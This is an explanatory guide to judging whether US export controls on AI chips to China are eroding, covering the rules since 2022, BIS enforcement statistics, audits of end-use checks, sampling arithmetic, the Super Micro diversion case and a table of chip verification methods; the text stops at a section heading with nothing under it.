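# How to tell whether AI chip export controls are eroding

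## What the chip controls restrict and what counts as erosion

United States export controls on AI chips are rules, in force since October 2022, that limit China's access to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence and to the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants licences under them and investigates violations. Japan and the Netherlands apply partly similar rules to chipmaking machines. Advanced chips have uses that run from medical diagnosis to modelling nuclear explosions, and the purpose of the controls, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), is to keep the technology from foreign militaries. (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

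Erosion is a lasting decline in how much export controls keep from their target, whatever the cause. It can happen without repeal, as when buyers find ways around the controls, officials grant exceptions, or the target country learns to make the goods itself. Judging erosion requires some knowledge of the goods, the licences, and the rules, which Washington has rewritten almost every year.

### Chips, servers and chipmaking machines

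An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. Most AI chips developed from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the Californian company Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games. Nvidia dominates the market. AMD is its main American rival, and Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. Few companies can manufacture such chips, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the high-bandwidth memory they depend on is also scarce.

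Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H100, the H200 and the cut-down H20. Blackwell (the B200 and B300) came next, and then Rubin.

A single chip is not much use for AI. Manufacturers commonly mount eight in a server, and Nvidia also sells racks of 72 that work as a unit. Data centre operators link hundreds or thousands of servers. A chip may therefore cross a border on its own, in a server or in a rack, which makes chips harder to count.

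The controls also restrict chipmaking equipment, which limits the chips China can make for itself later rather than those it can install now. Factories build a chip in layers by depositing material on a silicon wafer, printing a pattern on it with light (lithography) and etching away the rest. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print finer circuits than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A factory without EUV can partly compensate by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, at greater cost.

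### How a licence works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, with technical thresholds. A company that wants to send a listed item to a listed destination must apply for a licence, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The decision depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of sale. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named buyers, and selling them even ordinary goods may require a licence.

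The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment, such as chips made in Taiwan.

The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832.

The clearest example of a licence is the one for the H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer and that its shipments to China will be no more than half of its shipments of the same product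 to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so a Taiwanese-made H200 has to pass through American territory on its way to China. Licensed chips should therefore leave a paper trail that smuggled ones lack, which helps analysts.

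### The rules since October 2022

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, including Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified chips in China as the H800 and A800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

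The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that loophole a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective on 17 November 2023, replaced the link-speed test with tests of total performance and performance density, which is roughly performance for a given chip area. The October 2023 package also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

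In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which halted sales. In July it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). BIS approved sales in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 to require licences for advanced chips worldwide, with lighter treatment for close allies. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. On 12 May 2026, with the rule still not rescinded, the GAO concluded that this announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. BIS had not submitted the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that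 the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and warned exporters that they might be liable for sales made in the meantime, given a five-year limitation period. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, ending the uncertainty about the rule's current status. Between May 2025 and November 2026, however, companies in countries such as Singapore bought advanced chips without licences. BIS considered these purchases lawful, but the GAO's reasoning makes that doubtful.

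In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, and the January 2026 rule followed. China then restricted H200 imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

The latest change is the remote-access rule, which covers Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it also took effect on 19 November. Together with the older rules, it produces the following position in December 2026.

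| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker advanced chip, from the US to a buyer in China | Licence, case-by-case review |
| Blackwell or Rubin chip to China | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Advanced chip to a Chinese-owned company outside China | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, case-by-case review; buyers with a US parent exempt if the seller files monthly reports |
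| Advanced chip to the United Arab Emirates | Licence, except between preapproved companies |
| Advanced chips for a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Licence, case-by-case review |
| Chinese company renting from a data centre inside the US | Outside the remote-access rule |

The Emirates entry comes from Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, which Congress has not done.

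### Five routes of erosion

A chip is smuggled if it physically reaches China without a licence it needed. Diversion is broader and covers any movement of a controlled item away from its authorised buyer, place or use. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university on the US blacklist bought H200s in October 2026. If those chips entered China under a licence for someone else, they were diverted but not smuggled.

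Washington can ease the controls without anyone breaking the law, by raising a threshold, switching a review policy, granting more licences or declining to enforce a rule. It has done most of these since 2025. The main dispute in American policy is whether easing weakens the regime on balance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a total ban hands the Chinese market to Huawei and speeds up the development of rivals, whereas sales keep China dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, replied in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry regardless and that sales only help it in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Beijing's curbs on licensed H200s count against the dependence argument, because they suggest that Beijing does not want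 to depend on American technology. They do not show how much faster Huawei grows when Nvidia is absent.

A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia and use it over the internet. The chips stay where the exporter sent them, so a count of chips inside China would miss them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put rented computing abroad at 24% of China's AI computing power in an October report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, put it at a fifth and thought it could reach a third the following year.

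Chinese substitutes erode the controls by reducing the need for restricted goods. They include chips that Chinese companies design and have made in China or in foreign factories. Developing these substitutes can also involve violations. For example, BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in breach of US controls.

Partner countries can also stop matching the controls. If the Netherlands or Japan lets its companies sell or service machines that American companies are not allowed to, China's factories improve no matter how strictly Washington enforces its own list.

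### The same chips, a different verdict

Whether a shipment of chips to China breaks the export controls can depend on when it arrives. If 10,000 Nvidia H20 chips reached a data centre in Shenzhen in March 2025, they needed no licence, because Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the limits. If they arrived in May 2025 without a licence, they were smuggled. If they arrived that September under a licence of the kind BIS approved in August, they were legal.

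The data centre can do the same work in all three cases, but only the May delivery is a failure of enforcement that more inspectors might have prevented. The March and September deliveries resulted from decisions in Washington about what to allow. A figure for advanced chips in China therefore means little without knowing the rules on the day of delivery and the licences granted. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

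### Three questions that get confused

People who ask whether the controls are "working" may mean whether exporters and buyers obey the rules, whether China has less computing capacity than it would have had otherwise, or whether its military and AI progress is slower. The answers can differ. For example, DeepSeek built a strong model using H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules.

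Evidence about compliance ties particular chips to particular licences and places, and comes from inspections of buyers, prosecutions, shipping documents and sellers' records. The controls do not produce this evidence automatically. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the rules assume an ability to check end use after sale, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud, but do not provide any of these abilities. A lack of recorded violations is therefore weak evidence of compliance. Sometimes the rule is also unclear. BIS now holds that its 2023 controls already required a licence to export chips to a data centre that sells more than half its computing to a Chinese company. Its earlier guidance was that providing computing capacity is a service outside the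 regulations. Whether a 2024 rental deal looks lawful depends on which interpretation one applies.

To measure the controls' effect on China's computing capacity, an analyst adds up licensed sales, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented computing, and compares the total with what China would have had without controls. The total is hard to estimate, and nobody can observe what China would have had. The analyst also has to work out what caused any shortfall. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Leaving those chips idle lowers China's usable capacity, but American controls didn't cause it.

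The evidence of China's AI progress is the quality and timing of its models, developers' accounts of what holds them back and, for military uses, procurement records and fielded systems. Computing is only one input to this progress, and better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, so a narrowing or widening gap between Chinese and American models does not prove that the controls have leaked or held.

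Evidence that Chinese companies used restricted chips does not necessarily show that the chips were smuggled into China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models suggesting training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. The patterns point to the type of chip but not its location, and Chinese companies could rent Blackwells in Southeast Asia. The finding is good evidence that the controls did not keep Chinese companies from using Blackwells, but much weaker evidence of how they got access.

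### Adding up chips and stating doubt

Because chips differ so much in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one H100. To convert by TPP, they divide a chip's TPP by the H100's 15,832. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, or 3.4 H100e, so a thousand B300s make about 3,400 H100e. The 12-million threshold in the remote-access rule comes to 758 H100e, or just four racks of Nvidia's B300-based system, by the arithmetic in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). TPP ignores memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. The H20 has far fewer processing cores than an H100 but fast memory, so a TPP count understates its value for that work. Estimators who weight memory will get different totals from the same chips.

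Estimates of hidden quantities should also state their uncertainty, usually as a 90% interval, which is the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In a hypothetical case, an analyst estimates that smugglers moved 100,000 H100e in a year, with an interval from 30,000 to 300,000. Newspapers would print the middle figure, but the analyst would be only mildly surprised if the true value were three times higher or lower. The interval also covers only the errors that the analyst thought of, so it would not account for a smuggling channel that nobody suspected.

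Erosion is a change over time, so detecting it means comparing estimates from different years. Suppose next year's estimate is 150,000, a rise of 50%, with an equally wide range. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so whether we can judge the trend depends on the source of the uncertainty. Both estimates may rest on the same guess about the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that anyone ever discovers. If that guess is wrong by the same factor in both years, the error cancels when one year is divided by the other, and the rise may be fairly reliable even though neither total is. But if the detection rate itself changed because police or journalists began looking harder, the extra searching could account for the whole rise.

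## Reading enforcement statistics and end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes figures each year on its enforcement of export controls, and most of these figures rose steeply in 2025. BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, and counted 162 indictments, up from 112, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It also completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer to find out whether the buyer is genuine and whether the goods are where they should be.

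BIS takes the increases as a sign of much stronger enforcement. That may be right, but hardly any of this activity concerned AI chips. Two cases made up about $249 million of the $324 million total, and most of the rise. Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip design software, accounted for $174 million because it had sold to China's National University of Defense Technology. A fraud case about helicopter parts in the Philippines accounted for another $75 million. Without these two cases, the total would still be more than four times the 2024 figure.

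One settlement is enough to explain the rise in BIS's administrative penalties in 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that these penalties had already doubled compared with the previous year, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. In February, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, accepted a $252 million penalty, more than twice the $108 million total for all of 2025.

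The convictions have even less to do with AI chips. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, and none of the 63 whose defendants BIS names concerned AI chips (courts sealed the other two cases). Of the 63, 28 concerned guns or gun parts, many of them bound for Mexico and the Caribbean. BIS handles such cases because it took over export controls on many firearms from the State Department in 2020. Two other cases concerned chip technology. One was against Cadence, and the other was against a defendant who sent chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese buyer.

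In December 2025, after the fiscal year had ended, prosecutors announced the first conviction for smuggling AI technology. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a shell company in Texas, pleaded guilty in a scheme to export more than $160 million of advanced chips to China, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) lists BIS's Dallas office among the investigators of the network.

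### Why a count of cases is ambiguous

Suppose BIS did publish a separate count of AI chip cases. It would still be hard to interpret, because investigators find only some of the smuggling that happens:

cases found = smuggling × detection rate

Outsiders can see how many smuggling cases the government brings, but not how much smuggling occurs or what share of it investigators detect. Suppose smugglers send 100 consignments of chips to China in one year and investigators find 10% of them, which produces ten cases. The next year, smugglers send 150 consignments, but the detection rate falls to 6% because they have become more careful or BIS has moved some of its agents to Russian cases. That produces nine cases, so the case count falls by 10% even though smuggling has grown by half.

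The 45% rise in indictments in 2025, from 112 to 162, has the same problem. The counts would be the same if smuggling rose by 45% and detection stayed the same, if detection improved by 45% and smuggling stayed the same, or if smuggling halved and detection nearly tripled.

Independent evidence suggests that enforcement changed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, November 2026) describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also notes that government training and outreach for exporters has slowed. This evidence supports BIS's reading of the figures, but exporters who get less help may also make more honest mistakes, which can become cases without any increase in smuggling.

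Kessler said in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. With a backlog like that, the number of cases they complete each year depends almost entirely on how many agents are working, so smuggling could double with little change in the count.

Penalties also lag violations by years. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). During the audit period, BIS opened 290 cases about Russia and Belarus and closed seven. At four to five years per case, many of the administrative cases that BIS closed in 2025 would have begun in 2020 or 2021, before the chip controls existed, and a surge in chip smuggling in 2025 might not show up in penalties until about 2030. Indictments come sooner, but they also lag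 behind the smuggling.

Finally, a change in the rules changes the number of cases, as it did with the H20. The remote-access rule set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect in late November 2026. It made violations of the kind of unlicensed shipments to Malaysia that BIS had considered lawful in October. If cases involving Malaysia rise in 2027, the new rule alone could be the reason.

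### How an end-use check works

End-use checks seem to avoid these problems because BIS chooses where to look and does not have to wait for a tip. The share of checks that find a violation could in principle be used to estimate the share of shipments that are diverted, but the reliability of that estimate depends on how BIS picks the shipments and what happens during and after the visit.

To choose which shipments to check, BIS specialists search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for shipments, buyers or destinations that look risky. A supervisor approves their choices. The specialists then ask the American exporter for documents such as the licence, invoice and airway bill, and tell the foreign government or the buyer that a check is coming. The buyer typically gets a letter from the US embassy or consulate identifying the transactions, according to Diaz Trade Law's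 *BIS End-Use Checks*, a guide for exporters. The buyer therefore knows in advance which goods the visitors will want to see.

An export control officer based at an American embassy or consulate usually makes the visit. The officer looks for the goods, compares their use with the terms of the license, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings. A favorable rating means that the buyer is complying. An unfavorable rating means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to someone else. Unverified means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or nobody could find the business. An unverified rating therefore does not mean that the officer found a violation, although people often count unverified and unfavorable checks together.

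The specialist records the result and a supervisor decides the rating. After an unfavorable rating, the specialist should open an investigative lead and put the buyer on an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of future licence applications. After an unverified rating, the buyer should also go on the watch list, and BIS may add it to the public Unverified List, which bars it from receiving goods under licence exceptions. Since October 2022, if a host government keeps blocking the check for 60 days after that listing, BIS begins proceedings to put the buyer on the Entity List.

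BIS can make these visits before a shipment (a pre-license check) or afterwards (a post-shipment verification). Of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, only 54 came before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited buyers in advance for fewer than one application in 500. Officers nearly always arrive some time after the goods have shipped.

### China and Hong Kong, 2020 to 2024

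The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024, against 9.35 million exports. That is about one check for every 14,600 exports. The yearly number was 84 in both 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023, and 174 in 2024. Fiscal 2023 began in October 2022, the month BIS adopted the 60-day rule. The rule gave Chinese officials a reason to let inspectors in, so the 2023 increase may reflect better access more than greater suspicion.

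The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's case system, some after years. In 23 cases, involving goods worth $1.75 million in total, no officer had made the visit. BIS asked the auditors to black out sensitive details in the public version, which does not name the kinds of goods, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were chips.

Most of the other 76 visits took place, but specialists had not rated the results and submitted them for approval. BIS guidance allows ten days for that after a favorable result and five days otherwise. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more.

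Because of the delays, specialists failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list in 13 cases and failed to open an investigative lead in five. A company with an unsatisfactory check could therefore apply for its next licence without the extra screening. Managers did not know about this until the auditors told them, and BIS then added the missing entries or leads. The case system cannot send reminders, so staff have to open each record to see whether it is overdue.

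The figure of 642 verifications counts visits that were approved, at least 23 of which never happened. The auditors did not publish the ratings of the 642, so outsiders cannot tell how many went badly or compare one year with another.

BIS agreed with both of the auditors' recommendations, which were to have supervisors track checks from approval to closure and report on them to the assistant secretary. But Kessler objected to the finding that BIS had "not taken adequate action". He replied that checks are only one part of enforcement, and that the current administration was repairing the weaknesses of the last one. The auditors answered that checks are BIS's main way of verifying that exports have not been diverted. The evidence does not support blaming only the last administration, because the same audit office had reported in March 2020, during Trump's first term, that some checks stayed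 open for years.

### Russia and Belarus, 2022 and 2023

The auditors did publish ratings for the checks that BIS linked to Russia and Belarus. These ratings are relevant to the chip controls because the same system produced them and the problem is similar. The United States refuses licences for high-risk goods to Russia, so specialists look for goods that might reach it through third countries, as smuggled AI chips reach China through Southeast Asia.

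| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

Unfavorable ratings rose from 2 of 174 to 36 of 502. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Something changed, but not necessarily the amount of diversion.

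Diversion probably did grow. The United States imposed its strict controls on Russia in February 2022, almost five months into fiscal 2022, which gave Russian buyers a reason to go through intermediaries. But the controls also made more transactions illegal. An officer who visits a buyer in mid-2022 may also be asking about a shipment from 2021, when the rules were looser. One specialist told the auditors of looking at transactions that were 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. So part of the rise may simply reflect the time it took for checks to catch up with the new rules.

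Better policing is also a plausible explanation. BIS nearly tripled the number of end-use checks, and three of its ten overseas postings had existed only since 2022. Officers who know a place and its companies should find more problems.

The rise in violations in the table may also reflect changes in how checks were completed or rated. The share of checks rated either unfavorable or unverified barely moved, from 18% to 20%. Most of the change was a shift from unverified to unfavorable ratings. Officers may have gotten better at completing checks, or supervisors may have become readier to call a doubtful case a violation. The records are too poor to show whether either happened. Of 157 checks that the auditors examined, 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the case system, and for seven of them specialists could not find even the officer's report of the trip.

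The two years are hard to compare mainly because of how BIS chose which shipments to check. BIS has a document that defines which transactions are high risk, but most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. None of them did a risk assessment of their region, and they kept no record of why they picked one shipment over another. There were eight of them, so a change in one person's habits could shift the results for a whole group of countries.

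Follow-up was patchy here too. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. After the 94 unverified checks, specialists put only 26 of the parties on the watch list promptly and left 15 off altogether. The longest delay was 706 days. One supposed buyer in Hong Kong did not answer the request for a check and turned out to have no premises there. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

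BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20% of them were rated "non-favorable". That rate does show that officers found some violations, but it is equally compatible with widespread diversion that the checks mostly miss. If the rate had been 2%, BIS could have cited it as proof that buyers were complying. More than two thirds of the non-favorable ratings were unverified, meaning that the visits failed to establish anything. In summarising BIS's reply, the auditors wrote "unfavorable" where BIS had written "non-favorable", which overstates the number of violations found more than threefold.

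### What a sample of checks can prove

In fiscal 2024, BIS approved 174 verifications in China and Hong Kong. Suppose it had chosen the shipments at random, completed all 174 checks, and found no violations. How reassuring would that be?

If a share *r* of all shipments involves a violation, the chance that *n* random checks all come up clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a violation rate of 1%, that is 0.99 to the power of 174, or about 17%. So a clean result would be unsurprising even if one shipment in a hundred were going astray. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, statisticians usually ask which rate would produce a clean sheet only 5% of the time:

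(1 − *r*)¹⁷⁴ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 1.7%

If random checks find no violations, dividing three by the number of checks gives an approximate upper limit on the violation rate, at 95% confidence. For 174 checks, that limit is 1.7%. American companies made about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong that year, so about 30,000 shipments could have violated the rules even if all 174 checks were clean.

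In a random sample, the number of end-use checks matters much more than the share of exports they cover, which auditors have repeatedly criticized for being less than 1%. A clean result on 174 checks is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 1.7%, whether the officers drew them from 20,000 shipments or two million. The way BIS picks the checks also matters. BIS fairly objected that the percentage makes its coverage look worse than it is, because it counts all American exports, most of which fall outside its jurisdiction, and others, such as farm goods, that present no security risk.

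However, BIS does not choose which shipments to check at random, so the violation rate among checked shipments is not a reliable estimate of the overall rate. If 20 of 1,000 shipments have been diverted, the true rate is 2%. A specialist with good instincts might check 100 shipments and find 15 of the 20, a violation rate of 15%, while another working from an outdated list might check 100 and find none. Estimating the true rate from either result would require knowing how much better or worse than chance the specialist was at choosing shipments.

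If specialists reliably picked the riskiest shipments, clean results from targeted checks would be more reassuring than clean results from a random sample, because the unchecked shipments should be safer still. Drawing that conclusion requires evidence that the targeting works, but the auditors concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks contribute to compliance.

The figures also cover every kind of export that BIS polices, from machine tools to aircraft parts. BIS's annual report does not show how many of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 concerned AI chips, in which countries, or with what results. If 20 of them did, and all 20 found no violation, the true violation rate could still have been about 14%, even if BIS had chosen the checks at random. A table of checks on advanced chips by country and rating would be more useful to an outside analyst than the worldwide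 total.

### The Super Micro case

The calculation also assumes that an officer checking on a diverted shipment will notice that it is gone, which a March 2026 indictment gives reason to doubt. Prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and passed large quantities of them on to China.

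The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. Supermicro, which was not a defendant, announced that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor (Supermicro, 2026).

Liaw pleaded not guilty, Bloomberg reported in April (*Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). He still denied the charges in October, when Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Singapore is also investigating, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation,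 which the company disputes (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer*).

Prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a warehouse with non-working replica servers to satisfy inspectors, using them during an audit by Super Micro's own compliance staff in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the Commerce inspection to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer about servers that were already in China. When they announced the charges, prosecutors called this an attempt to pass the inspection and did not disclose whether it succeeded. They also had surveillance footage of the replicas being prepared, which an officer on an ordinary visit would not see.

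So it would be wrong to cite the case as proof that BIS gave a favorable rating to a warehouse of fakes. It does show that a visit can go ahead as planned, with the right number of boxes in the right place, when the goods are in another country. Advance notice makes this easier. So does the fact that an idle server in storage is much harder to tell from a replica than one that is running. (Technical checks on the chips themselves would avoid the problem, if they worked.)

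Deception of this kind raises the upper limit calculated earlier. If officers recognise only half of the violations at the sites they visit, 174 clean random checks are consistent with a violation rate of up to 3.4%, double the original limit. If smugglers prepare for nearly every visit, clean checks provide almost no evidence of compliance, however many there are.

Prosecutors in this case allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Those weeks fall in fiscal 2025, but BIS's list of convictions for that year contains no AI chip case, so anyone using the list to measure chip smuggling would have put it at zero. Each large case that prosecutors prove sets a minimum for the amount smuggled, and estimates of the total have to start from such minimums and then guess at the detection rate. If the allegation holds up, the minimum here is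 $510 million. The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors have not claimed that all of them went to China.

### Staff, software and money

BIS says it makes few checks because it has few people to make them. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst at ten locations abroad, plus two US-based agents who travelled to other countries. That group did most of the work on 2,988 checks over the two years. BIS told the auditors that the number of officers and the amount of travel money affect how many checks it can do.

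A June 2025 GAO review reports that BIS completed 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, a rise of 46%. Enforcement positions rose 44%, from 171 in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024. The two periods differ by a year, but the number of checks seems to have mostly followed the number of staff. The number of checks measures effort, and a rise in it is not evidence that BIS has become more suspicious of anyone.

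BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but 104 of the 182 new ones went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign interference, which is separate from export controls. The number of staff who handle licences barely changed, from 217 to 218, while the applications they processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 positions were vacant. The GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

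BIS's case system, designed to track investigations, makes each person less productive because it cannot combine data from different sources or flag risky shipments. Specialists instead search millions of shipping records with filters and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. BIS rejected the auditors' proposal for a cost study as redundant, saying it was already working on automated tools as funding allowed.

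The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would raise BIS's enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement positions. If Congress agrees, cases and checks should both rise over the following years even if smuggling stays the same, because more agents will work through the backlog of leads. Dividing the number of cases by the number of investigators would correct for some of this increase, but the backlog and the time new agents take to become productive would still distort the result.

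The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check each year. BIS refused, saying an arbitrary target would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan. Both sides were arguing about how to catch more violators, and for that purpose BIS has a point, since a few careful visits to the right places may catch more than many hurried ones.

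Measuring erosion would take a different kind of check. BIS could set aside 300 visits a year, about a sixth of the current total, for randomly chosen shipments of advanced chips, and ask to see the servers running. If officers found no violations, that would put an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate, provided they could recognize a diverted shipment when they visited one. Repeating the exercise the next year would show whether the rate had changed a lot. The drawback is that most of these visits would be to honest buyers.

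## Verifying where chips are after sale

US officers can visit a site to check whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be, but there are other ways to find out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that the United States could put in place within about a year. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that first published the paper.

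They rate a method's effectiveness as high if even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find it hard to evade, medium if a sophisticated smuggler could evade it, and low if a moderately resourced one could. The ratings are their own untested judgements.

| Method | What it observes | Who would run it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Whether licences, invoices, waybills and warehouse logs agree | BIS, exporter or private auditor | Low |
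| On-site inspection | Chips and serial numbers in the building | BIS or auditor | High |
| Fixed cameras | Live video of the server rooms | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Whatever the auditor tells staff to film | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Random return request | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip within a day or two | BIS or auditor | High |
| Delay-based location check | How fast a running chip replies to a server at a known place | Chipmaker builds it; exporters or users run it | High |
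| Customer check | The buyer's owners, addresses and links to blacklisted companies | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| Audit of customer checks | Whether the exporter did them properly | Auditor, with BIS review | Medium |
| Line-of-business check | Whether the buyer's business fits the use it declared | Auditor | Low |
| Audit of cloud providers | How much computing each customer received | Provider reports to BIS or an auditor | Medium |

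### Documents, visits and cameras

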